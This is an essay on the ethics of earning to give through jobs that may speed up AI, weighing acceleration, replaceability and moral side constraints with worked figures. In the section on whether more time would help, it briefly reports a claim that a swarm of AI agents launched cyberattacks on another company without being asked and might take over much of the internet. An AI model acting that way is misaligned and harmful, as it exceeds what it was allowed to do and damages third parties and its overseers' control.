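# Earning to give through jobs that may speed up AI or cause other harm

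## What the choice is and how the debate arose

Earning to give means choosing a better-paid job to donate a large part of the extra income. Many people do it in ordinary professions such as software engineering or medicine. The debate is about people who take jobs that may cause harm, hoping their donations will do enough good to outweigh it.

Consider an engineer who fears that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and wants to make that less likely. She has job offers from a frontier AI company, a trading firm and a nonprofit that does AI safety research. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models, and this one wants her to help train its next model. Suppose the AI company pays $600,000 a year, the trading firm $500,000 and the nonprofit $150,000, and she would live on $150,000 whichever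 job she took. Ignoring tax, she could then give away $450,000 a year at the AI company, $350,000 at the trading firm and nothing at the nonprofit.

The job at the AI company is capabilities work, which mainly makes AI systems more able rather than safer. She has reason to worry about acceleration, which means bringing very powerful AI sooner and leaving everyone less time to prepare for it. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice and is closely associated with earning to give. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) holds that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies speed up progress, including those in sales, HR and fundraising. It makes an exception for some roles aimed directly at reducing risk, such as safety research and information security. Someone who gives away her salary from one of those roles has a different and probably easier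 choice than our engineer.

How much harm (or good) she would do depends on her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't. If she turns the AI company down, it will presumably hire someone else, who will do similar work and donate little. So her effect on AI progress may be much smaller than her work there would suggest, while her effect on donations is nearly the whole sum she gives. Much of the case for taking such jobs rests on this asymmetry.

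### A definition that leaves the hard case out

Under 80,000 Hours' current definition, the engineer would not be earning to give at the AI company, however much she donated, because she believes that capabilities work is harmful. *Earning to give* applies the term to people who take a better-paid job than they otherwise would and believe the job is "morally neutral or positive". They must also give much of the additional income, usually between a fifth and a half of their whole pay, to recipients they consider highly effective. The trading job meets the moral requirement if she thinks trading is harmless.

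The definition of earning to give did not always include the condition about harm. 80,000 Hours' *Defining ‘Earning to Give’* (2015) required only that a person deliberately pursue a high-earning career to do good through donations, and give away a very significant share of their income, at least 20% for anyone who earned more than the average in rich countries. A harmful job such as arms dealing could therefore qualify.

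The newer wording also leaves some room for argument because it depends on what the worker believes. If two engineers do the same work, and one trusts the company while the other fears it, only the first is earning to give. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers help the most people?* instead defines the term by the job's "neutral or small positive direct impact", which would treat both engineers the same way. But "neutral" is ambiguous, because an engineer who is convinced that her replacement would do exactly the same work could call her job neutral for that reason, even if the work is harmful, and so count it as earning to give.

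A job she believes is harmful falls outside the definition, but she might still be justified in taking it. The dispute is about whether she would be.

### The Weak Claim and the Strong Claim

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave the best-known argument that it can. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013; in print 2014) defended two claims, one stronger than the other.

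The Weak Claim is that it is typically better to donate from a well-paid, morally innocuous career than to work for a charity. A career is innocuous in this sense if there is no strong reason against it that is independent of its results, such as a rule against harming people. Examples include engineering, private medicine and flying planes.

To support it, he describes Sophie, a graduate who can either work as a doctor for a charity in the developing world for $50,000 a year or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two thirds. He gives four arguments for the second option. Her donations could pay for two charity workers in her place. She can send the money to the best charity she knows of, whereas she can only work where there is a job for her. She can redirect the money if she later changes her mind about which cause matters most. And if she turns down the charity job, someone else will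 fill it and do most of the same good, while nobody else will make her donations.

MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate could donate enough to fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined. He also guesses that half the good of her own charity work would have happened without her. On these figures, she does 40 times as much good by donating as by working at the charity (2 × 10 ÷ 0.5).

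Most of that advantage comes from the factor of ten, which doesn't carry over well to our engineer. Her nonprofit offer may come from the organisation she would otherwise fund, in which case the factor drops from ten to one and the advantage falls from 40 to four. It falls further if the nonprofit could not easily find someone as good. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* says that many areas are shorter of talent than of money. Where that is true, the Weak Claim can fail for a person with the right skills.

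The Strong Claim, the one that matters for harmful jobs, is that donating from a morally controversial career is often better than donating from an innocuous one that pays less. A career is controversial if there is typically a strong non-consequentialist reason against it. MacAskill's examples are jobs in petrochemical companies, the arms industry, and some parts of finance, such as speculation on wheat that makes prices more volatile and so hurts the global poor.

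The word "typically" matters because he accepts that there is usually a strong moral reason against such careers. He argues that, in common circumstances, that reason does not apply to a person who takes one in order to give. This may be because someone else in the job would have done at least as much harm, or because the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. He ranks careers by how much altruistic reason a person has to choose them, and does not address what anyone is obliged to do.

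He does not extend the Strong Claim to careers he calls reprehensible, such as hit man, concentration camp guard, drug dealer and child trafficker. The non-consequentialist reasons against these are typically much stronger. He adds that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to do such work, and that if she did, she would discredit the idea of giving through one's career.

In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Banking as an ethical career* (November 2011), MacAskill, then writing as Will Crouch, argued that a banker who gives away half his earnings does far more good than a charity worker. The first commenter showed that each of his arguments applied equally well to a professional killer, and asked whether he could join 80,000 Hours. MacAskill, who had met the hit man comparison before, replied with the doctrine of double effect, on which a person may cause harm as an unintended side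 effect of pursuing a much greater good, but not as a means to it. He argued that a hit man kills in order to make money, whereas a banker who does harm would happily earn the same money without causing it.

The commenter still had a point. The post's arguments alone do not distinguish the banker from the killer, so MacAskill needed a further moral principle. Capabilities work is legal and sought after, which suggests that it belongs in the controversial class, but an engineer who believes that her employer may help to cause human extinction could reasonably wonder whether it does.

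### From banking to AI companies

The idea of earning to give is older than the term. In the 18th century John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, urged his followers to gain all they could and give all they could, provided they did not hurt their neighbour in doing so. MacAskill (2011), in *Against the common-sense view of ethical careers*, already defended both the Weak and the Strong Claim, but called the practice "professional philanthropy". That label did not last. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer who with his wife gave away about half their income, complained in *Professional Philanthropy* (2012), on his blog jefftk, that many people took it to mean already having a lot of money and giving it away full time.

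In these years finance was the standard example, though the Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health law centre at Harvard, published the same argument about corporate law. Enthusiasm for earning to give then cooled somewhat. 80,000 Hours asked its staff in 2015 what share of altruistic graduates should aim to earn to give in the long term. The median answer was 15%. Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, reported the figure in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give long term* (2015) and argued for 50% or more. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* reported MacAskill's admission that pushing the idea so heavily had been "a marketing strategy".

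The advice on harm became more cautious too. 80,000 Hours first published its article on harmful jobs, which MacAskill co-wrote, in June 2017. Its default position is that people should not take a career that directly causes significant harm, even for the greater good, and it now cites the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX as a warning. This position is in tension with the Strong Claim, because the article lists weapons development among the jobs that might be ruled out, and MacAskill had included the arms industry among his examples of careers that could be worth taking. The two don't flatly contradict each other, since a controversial job need not be seriously harmful.

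Attention has since moved to AI companies. The 2023 80,000 Hours guide treats their high pay as a possible source of donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how charities are preparing for money from Anthropic's staff. The company's public listing, covered in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, brought that prospect closer.

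The move changed the problem because the engineer's job may worsen the same risk that her donations are supposed to reduce, whereas a wheat speculator who funds malaria nets does harm in one place and good in another. The closest case in MacAskill's paper is a petrochemical engineer who funds work against climate change, and his defence of her depends on assuming that her replacement would cause at least as much pollution.

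### Three separate questions

People who argue about these jobs often fail to separate three questions: whether the job does more good than harm, whether it is permissible, and whether it is the best option available. Each question involves different concepts.

| Concept | Meaning | Question it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Bringing the arrival of very powerful AI forward in time | Net good |
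| Replaceability | The degree to which someone else would do the same work if this person did not | Net good |
| Value shift | A change in a worker's beliefs or aims caused by the job, which she would not have endorsed beforehand | Net good, since it can end the donations |
| Side constraint | A moral rule against doing certain things even when doing them would bring about more good | Permissibility |
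| Moral offsetting | Doing a separate good act meant to cancel the wrongness of a harm one causes | Permissibility |
| Complicity | Sharing responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, by contributing to it or joining in it | Permissibility |
| Integrity | Acting in accord with one's own deepest moral commitments | Permissibility, and which option is best for this person |

A job that does net harm, even counting the donations, can be ruled out, but one that does net good may still be wrong to take. The harmful-job article from 80,000 Hours compares some such jobs to killing one person and using the organs to save five, which almost everyone thinks is wrong even though it saves more lives than it takes. It compares others to telling a lie to save three lives, which seems fine. The hard part is working out which comparison fits a given job, and a larger donation does not automatically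 settle that.

A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would say that permissibility is not a separate question. But consequentialism is a minority view among philosophers. In a survey the article cites, fewer than a quarter of 931 respondents accepted or leaned toward it.

Replaceability causes much of the confusion. "Someone else would do it anyway" is a claim about what difference the engineer makes, so it bears directly on net good. People often treat it as also showing that the work is morally permissible, but that requires a further argument, of the kind MacAskill tries to give.

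Even a beneficial and permissible job may be the wrong one to take. The engineer could donate $450,000 a year from the AI company or $350,000 from the trading firm. If trading is harmless, the AI job's only advantage over it is the extra $100,000 a year, which must outweigh the harm from any acceleration she causes. The nonprofit is harder to compare because she would be giving it labour instead of money. 80,000 Hours suggests asking such organisations which they would rather have, so she could ask the nonprofit whether it would prefer her or $350,000 a year.

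## How a job can speed up AI, and whether that is harmful

The usual argument that the engineer would do harm at the AI company has three premises:

1. Her work brings very powerful AI sooner.
2. If it comes sooner, people have less time to make it safe.
3. Less time raises the risk of a catastrophe.

80,000 Hours considers this argument very powerful, but not decisive in every case. Even someone who accepts all three premises needs to know how much sooner a job would bring about powerful AI, because the choice is much easier for an engineer who brings it forward by an hour than for one who brings it forward by a month.

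### From one person's work to faster progress

A job speeds up AI most directly by contributing to training, the process by which a model learns from data. A company makes its next model more capable mainly by using more computing power and data, or by using them more efficiently. 80,000 Hours' impression is that scaling up contributes most to acceleration, though better algorithms and data may matter a good deal too. Our engineer's job contributes directly to training.

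Work that comes after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular use, probably speeds up AI less, because it does little to improve the next generation of models directly. But it does improve the company's products, and better products bring in revenue and investment that the company can spend on its next training run. Sales, marketing and much of the ordinary engineering at a frontier company speed up AI in the same indirect way.

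Fundraisers bring in money for AI companies directly rather than through a product. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects answers from people it considered well informed about AI risk. One of them singled out fundraising and hyping a company's results as work that does a lot for capabilities but teaches little that is useful in safety work. Another worried that when AI companies look exciting and profitable, more people start them. Recruiters can also have a large effect, since one who brings in five strong researchers may speed up progress more than she could by doing research herself.

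Jobs in chips and data centres may also speed up AI. In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and his colleague Marina Favaro argued that chip production, power grids and network bandwidth may now limit AI progress more than intelligence does, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*. If they are right, someone who gets a data centre connected to the grid could speed up AI more than another researcher would. 80,000 Hours accordingly extends many of its concerns about frontier companies to hardware firms such as Nvidia.

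An investor can speed up AI without working in the industry. Elon Musk's company xAI raised $20 billion in a single funding round to accelerate its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Someone who invested $1 million in that round supplied 1/20,000 of the total. Buying existing shares on a stock exchange does less, because the money goes to the seller. It helps the company only by slightly raising the share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money later and to pay staff in shares.

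| Job | How it could speed up AI | Where the link becomes thin |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher or engineer on large training runs | Makes the next model more able | Her result may duplicate what others are about to find |
| Engineer on a frontier company's products | Raises revenue, which pays for training | The company needs chips and research ideas as well as money |
| Fundraiser or recruiter at a frontier company | Brings in capital or researchers | Investors and applicants may come anyway |
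| Chip designer or data-centre engineer | Adds computing power | Some of it goes to uses other than frontier AI |
| Quantitative trader | Adds to profits that the firm may invest in AI | The firm may invest nothing in AI |
| Software engineer at a firm that uses AI | Helps her employer, a paying customer | One customer supplies a tiny share of the revenue |

The trading job is hard to classify. Trading usually has nothing to do with building AI, and a trading firm that hires a machine learning engineer may even slow AI slightly by keeping her away from the companies that train frontier models. But trading profits can also fund AI development. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund that paid for its early work. So our engineer should find out whether the trading firm funds AI companies or does general AI research of its own.

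The discussion under *Request*, a post that urges people to stop advancing AI capabilities, contains a rough rule for ordinary software work. A reader asked how to judge jobs now that so many of them involve AI. The answer was that building applications of existing AI is fine, but front-end or infrastructure work for a company that advances capabilities is not. This seems about right, although the line isn't sharp, because a very successful application can send a lot of money to the company whose model it runs on.

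### How much sooner

One respondent in *Anonymous advice* tried to estimate how much a single person contributes. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds about 1/6,000 to the field. If progress speeds up in proportion, she brings powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half for each year she works.

That calculation treats all researchers as equally productive, which they surely aren't. Coelho, in *Vim vs. VSCode*, asked other forum users how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the speed of frontier progress. He wondered whether one could assume about 10,000 researchers, with the most productive 20% doing 80% of the work. On that assumption, each of the top 2,000 accounts for an average of about three and a half hours of progress a year, and each of the other 8,000 for about 13 minutes. If the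 same pattern holds within the top group, and again within the top 20% of that group, 80 people do just over half of all the work, and each accounts for an average of more than two days of progress a year.

The figures are rough because no one has measured these contributions, and they don't account for anyone replacing a person who leaves. But they suggest that the effect depends enormously on the researcher. Another respondent in the survey considered an extreme case, an employee whose brilliant idea would bring powerful AI forward by six months, and said that such an employee should probably keep the idea from her employer.

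Adding up contributions in this way can also mislead, because researchers at one company share chips. If our engineer doesn't take the job, her colleagues can run experiments on the chips she would have used. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports what AI researchers thought would limit progress if AI greatly sped up research work. Most named the time it takes to run experiments, which depends on computing power. If computing power is already the main limit, one more engineer speeds up progress only a little.

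How far this is true depends on how easily researchers' labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is high, a company short of chips can make up for the shortage with more or cleverer researchers, but when it is close to zero, extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) offers a first estimate for frontier AI companies, using two models. Labour and computing power are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but the elasticity is about zero in the second, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data on wages and research computing were limited, so it would be unwise to rely on either result.

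Some jobs would still be harmful if computing power were scarce. A shortage would make chip designers and data-centre engineers more important, as well as anyone who finds a way to train the same model with fewer chips. Our engineer could be one of those people, depending on what the company has her do.

### When AI does much of the research

The estimates above count human researchers, but AI systems now do a good part of the work. Outlook Business reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at about 26% in September, up from almost nothing in February. Claude leads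 a task when it carries it out from start to finish on a simple instruction while a person supervises. The company had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering tasks, none with full autonomy.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and it used a version of Claude to rate the work before people checked the results. Also, eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, thinks many of the claims that AI is speeding up AI research are credible, but finds it hard to tell by how much.

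Although AI agents now do so much of the work, a single engineer may matter more than before, because she directs so many of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. It treats the tasks as complements, so a lot of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. In the limiting case, where research needs every task in fixed proportions and AI labour is plentiful, research output is L/(1 − α), where L is the number of human researchers and 1 − α is the share of tasks that only humans can do. If AI takes over four fifths of the tasks, each researcher then gets five times as much done.

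Agents would speed up our engineer's colleagues too, so she wouldn't necessarily bring powerful AI forward by five times as much. Suppose powerful AI is six years away and 6,000 equally good researchers are working on it. One more who works until it arrives would bring it forward by about nine hours. If agents make everyone five times as productive, powerful AI is 1.2 years away, and she would bring it forward by less than two hours. She would matter more if she were much better than her colleagues at directing agents, or if companies came to need far fewer people.

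That model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats each of these as a possible bottleneck, along with human labour and the computing power that runs the agents. The engineer is valuable if agents can help with only some parts of research, because people are then scarce. But if chips for experiments are what's scarce, she adds little, however many agents she directs.

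### Whether a later start would be more dangerous

Slower AI progress now could mean faster progress later, so speeding AI up doesn't necessarily leave less time to make it safe. Suppose that very powerful AI is only one algorithm away, and that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year. If researchers find the algorithm two years later than they otherwise would, they can run it on four times as many chips. This build-up of unused potential is called a hardware overhang. It might make AI go from manageable to very powerful quite suddenly. People would then have less time with models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. Those are probably the best models for safety researchers to study.

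A respondent in *Anonymous advice* argued that heavy spending on large models now leaves less room for a sudden jump in spending when powerful AI is close. Another pointed out that if AI comes earlier, fewer organisations may be able to build it at the critical moment. The same respondent also listed drawbacks of an earlier arrival, including less time for work on governance and for safety-minded people to reach senior positions.

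The overhang argument gives a reason to make progress on software while chips accumulate, so it doesn't support the work of a chip designer, who adds to the supply of chips. It is also a weaker defence of our engineer's job than it first appears. Companies buy chips largely because AI models are useful, so slower progress on models should also slow the growth in chips. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI defended fast development partly by arguing that society needs to adapt gradually, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, pursued large ventures to produce more computing power.

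The amount of idle hardware also matters. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a shortage of computing power in the second quarter of 2026, following a surplus. When companies already use almost every chip they can get, there is little spare capacity for a new algorithm to use. A delay of several years could still create an overhang, but one engineer who declines a job delays AI progress by hours.

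### Whether more time would make AI safer

Extra time lowers the risk only if people can do something useful with it. One of the survey's respondents argued that some safety problems take a certain number of years however many people work on them. In the respondent's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without very powerful AI and 10 years with it, and humanity has five years after such AI arrives before someone causes a disaster. People could solve half the problem in those five years, but the other half would take 10 years of work before the AI arrives, so anyone who speeds up its arrival makes failure more likely.

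Others think early work achieves much less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes that a pause in 2023, when many people called for one, would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares safety research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thinks the situation has changed, and now wants companies to improve their models more slowly.

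His first reason is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). His second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used that time to make AI follow human intentions.

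Amodei's plan has three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed on the need to slow down. So the head of the kind of company our engineer might join now accepts much of the argument against her job, at least for the present. He doesn't conclude that people should refuse to work there, and he opposes halting development.

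OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against dangerous AI (quoted in Willison 2026). Powerful AI could, for example, secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents. If attackers will soon have such systems whatever a careful company does, a delay at that company could raise the risk. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

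The steps companies have taken so far would delay AI by much less than a year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter about the industry, reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. It will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks that companies should stop altogether. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about one to one and a half years, roughly the time Amodei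 hopes to gain.

A legal waiting period would limit how much any one engineer could speed up AI, since her work could shorten the rest of the cycle, including training, but not the wait.

### Whether it helps if a careful company leads

Some people accept that speeding up AI in general is bad, but make an exception for the most careful company. If powerful AI is coming anyway, they would rather that company built it first. It could also test its systems thoroughly, warn others of dangers and set standards for the industry. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously, but advises people to avoid jobs that mainly help a company succeed unless they trust its leadership and structures a great deal.

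Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives an insider's version of the argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He argues that a successful company can make responsible behaviour advantageous, and denies that this means building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works better for a leading company, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

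In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses that concession to argue that Anthropic's race to build more powerful AI pushes its competitors to race as well. He also argues that even Anthropic's safety standards fall far short. Since Amodei also admits that a company can influence the others from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the benefits of leading outweigh the harms.

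For our engineer, the argument depends on which company made the offer. If it is more careful than its competitors, her work may help it stay ahead of them and draw talent, chips and investment away from them. But if its progress makes the others hurry, or if its methods leak, she speeds them up as well. Staff at several companies may also each believe that theirs is the careful one, and they can't all be right. An engineer who thinks her employer is reckless cannot use this argument.

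### When capabilities work helps safety research

Some work makes AI both more capable and safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It makes models easier to control, and many people consider it a safety technique. It has arguably also sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is a better product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind still reduces risk overall, but says people disagree sharply about which research does.

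More capable models can also help safety researchers directly. One proposed method, called debate, has AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors, and it only works with models that argue well. A respondent in *Anonymous advice* used examples like this to argue that the label "capabilities" is little help in judging whether a project is good or bad. But another respondent thought that while much of the most promising safety research also advances capabilities, capabilities work rarely helps safety, and then only by accident.

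This exception probably covers little of what our engineer would do. Training a bigger model gives safety researchers a better model to study, but it also gives everyone else a more powerful one. And the company may spend little on studying it. According to Reporter.gr, about 6% of Anthropic's research computing recently went to safety work.

### What the surveyed experts advised

80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether, in general, someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take a role that advances AI capabilities. Eleven answered, all anonymously. Here is one way to sort their answers.

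Four were fairly favourable. One thought the effective altruism community worries too much about speeding up AI, because a single engineer usually has little effect and can easily do enough good to outweigh it. Another said people early in their careers should probably take such a job if it suited them. A third, the source of the 1/6,000 figure, valued having people throughout the industry who worry about AI risk. The fourth endorsed only certain safety research that is closely tied to capabilities.

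Another four gave conditional answers. Their conditions included a clear benefit for safety and precautions against the influence of colleagues. One would accept someone doing capabilities work at a large company if that person improved trust between the leading companies. In this respondent's view, honestly reducing by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it would be a significant contribution, but a 0.1% reduction might be too little.

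The remaining three were strongly opposed. One offered the rule of thumb "don't advance capabilities", and said that if it has to happen at all, it should happen in private. Another thought it unacceptable to publish capabilities advances or draw more people into the field, and said that anyone who could not avoid contributing to humanity's destruction should not work.

The survey is better evidence of how widely informed people disagree than of which side is right. 80,000 Hours chose whom to ask partly because it knew their views differed, and half did not reply. It believes the answers fairly represent the wider group, but readers cannot check this or find out which respondents worked for AI companies. None of the eleven respondents mentioned donations. The benefits they had in mind were mostly skills, influence and better safety research, so even the favourable answers do not directly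 support taking the job to earn money to donate.

The answers are also old. 80,000 Hours used them for its 2023 guide to frontier AI companies, and ran two follow-up surveys before revising it in August 2024. The respondent with the 1/6,000 estimate had added that speeding up AI "today" did little harm to safety compared with the benefit of being better placed nearer the critical period. If Amodei is right about where AI now stands, that period is much closer, and this reason for taking a capabilities job is weaker.

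## Whether someone else would do the work anyway

The estimate that one more researcher brings powerful AI forward by an hour and a half a year assumes that her job would otherwise go unfilled. Usually the company would hire someone else. According to the replaceability argument, our engineer is therefore responsible only for the harm that happens with her in the job minus the harm that would happen with the next candidate in it.

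Suppose she would bring powerful AI forward by 90 minutes for each year she works there, and the next candidate would bring it forward by 80. By this argument, the harm she does is the difference, 10 minutes a year. If the next candidate were a better engineer and would bring it forward by 100 minutes a year, she would slightly delay powerful AI by taking the job.

### Sophie at the petrochemical company

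MacAskill develops the argument with a second choice for Sophie, his graduate who wants to give away most of a high salary. This time her best-paid option is engineering for a petrochemical company, which adds to climate change. CO2 emissions slightly harm everyone in the world and some future people. But if Sophie refuses the job, someone else will take it, and MacAskill sees no reason to think that she would cause more emissions than that person. So taking the job makes nobody worse off and makes the people who benefit from her donations better off. He says that if the worst-off people in the world understood the situation, every one of them would ask her to take the job.

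He also suggests that Sophie might do less harm than her replacement. Unlike the typical petroleum engineer, she cares about emissions, so she may find ways to reduce them without giving up any income. This seems plausible at a refinery, where an engineer can sometimes cut waste and save her employer money, but less plausible at a frontier AI company. If faster progress is itself the harm, our engineer can reduce it mainly by doing her job worse, which tends to mean fewer raises and promotions.

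Working badly on purpose has its own drawbacks. In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons and plans to work as slowly as he can without getting fired. Glover warns that someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to keep the deceit out of the rest of his life.

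Our engineer could do less harm in honest ways, such as choosing projects that contribute little to the next model or arguing for more safety testing. But someone else hired for the job might do the same, particularly at a company that attracts people who worry about AI risk.

### Why replacement is only partial

Sophie's case assumes that someone else would do the job much as she would, though MacAskill grants in a footnote that replacement can be considerably more complex. One complication is that the number of jobs isn't fixed. When another person becomes willing to do a kind of work, employers can hire a little more cheaply and usually employ more people in total.

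How many more depends on two quantities. The elasticity of demand measures how strongly employers respond to pay. If it is 2, a 1% fall in pay leads them to employ 2% more people. The elasticity of supply measures how strongly workers respond. If it is 0.5, a 1% fall in pay leads 0.5% of them to leave for other work. Taking both as positive numbers, one extra willing worker adds this many jobs:

demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

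With these figures, each new worker adds 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8, of a job. Suppose one more worker joins an industry of 1,000. Pay has to fall by 0.04% to make room for her. At that lower pay, employers create 0.8 of a job (0.08% of 1,000) and 0.2 of a worker leaves (0.02% of 1,000), which together make one place. If employers and workers respond equally strongly to pay, the newcomer adds half a job and pushes out half a worker.

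The figure of eight tenths of an engineer is an average over many similar cases. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) gives the example of a newcomer who lowers an hourly wage from $15.01 to $15.00. If there is an even chance that the lower wage leads to one more hire, she adds half a job on average.

Real employers probably ignore a change of one cent. They may revise their plans only when the effects of many newcomers have built up, but then each newcomer has a small chance of triggering a large change. Philosophers discuss the same structure in other settings, such as a shopper buying one chicken. Kagan (2011), *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects the idea that a single purchase makes no difference to how many chickens the shop orders. *Consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) summarises the reply as saying that the shopper may have a 1/N chance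 of affecting N chickens, or one chicken on average. Similarly, if a company opens a new team whenever it has found 20 good engineers, each of them has something like a 1 in 20 chance of determining whether 20 people start work.

Budolfson (2018) rejects this appeal to expected consequences in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. The appeal does seem to depend on how sensitive the system is to one person's choice. If a shop throws away unsold chickens and pays little attention to small changes in sales, each shopper may have much less than a 1/N chance of making a difference. An AI company's hiring could be just as insensitive if its budget fixes the number of engineers for the year.

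80,000 Hours offers rough figures for several kinds of work, while warning that economists know little about elasticities in individual industries.

| Kind of work | Jobs one extra worker adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of licences or training places | Close to 0 | Employers or regulators cap the number |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
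| Charities | Perhaps 0.5 to 1 | Workers strongly want to stay, even at lower pay |
| Very specialised jobs | Close to 1 | The employer can't find enough suitable people |

Frontier AI doesn't fit well into any row. Many engineers could move into trading or other software work, which suggests a figure below 0.5. But some badly want to work on AI and would stay even if pay fell a little, which suggests a higher figure. The industry also has few employers, and in such markets an extra worker adds slightly more jobs than the formula implies. For the rarest skills, the figure could be close to 1.

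Our engineer's harm depends heavily on where she falls in this range. If she adds half a job, she displaces half of a worker who would have brought powerful AI forward by 80 minutes a year, so her harm is 50 minutes a year (90 minus 40). If she adds 0.8 of a job, it is 74 minutes (90 minus 16). With full replacement, it would be only 10 minutes.

Some employers don't seem to hire someone else when a candidate turns them down. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, says that Jane Street, a trading firm popular with people who earn to give, hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so a person who joins takes nobody else's place. A commenter on his post doubted that each person who joins therefore adds a full job, because as more people enter finance, returns to the work fall and firms gradually raise their standards, which brings the result closer to ordinary supply and demand.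 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on the same post, said that taking a job usually adds 0.2 to 0.8 jobs.

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2022), by Simon Jäger and Jörg Heining, studies what happens to firms when a worker dies. The results indicate that replacing workers costs firms enough that both they and their existing workers benefit from continuing the employment. This is some evidence against perfect replacement, but it mostly concerns people already in a job, so it bears more directly on whether our engineer should quit after three years than on whether she should accept the offer.

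The ratio also depends on the time period. Hurst, Kehoe and colleagues (2025) point to evidence that employers find it harder to substitute one kind of worker for another in the short run than in the long run. For example, when minimum wages change relative pay, employment changes little at first. This would lower the demand elasticity over the next year or two. But supply also responds slowly, since it takes years to train an AI researcher, so the ratio could move in either direction. If the dangerous period is close, the relevant figures are the short-run ones, which are hard to guess.

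### Where the displaced candidate goes

These calculations assume that the person our engineer pushes out does no AI work elsewhere, but he may well do some. If he joins a competing AI company, the industry keeps his 80 minutes a year and gains her 90.

For this reason, applying the formula to a single company can be misleading. If companies and workers were interchangeable, a company that paid slightly less than its competitors would lose all its staff. Supply to that company would be infinitely elastic, so under the formula our engineer would add no jobs there. But the people she displaced would work for its competitors instead. Someone worried about AI progress in general should apply the formula to frontier AI as a whole. The figure for one company matters more to someone who thinks that company is unusually reckless.

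The displaced candidate could also do something useful. If he joins the nonprofit that wanted to hire our engineer, her decision partly swaps the two of them, and it harms safety research less than it seemed to. If he writes software for a retailer, he probably has little effect on AI risk, though he may displace somebody there, who then looks for another job, and so on.

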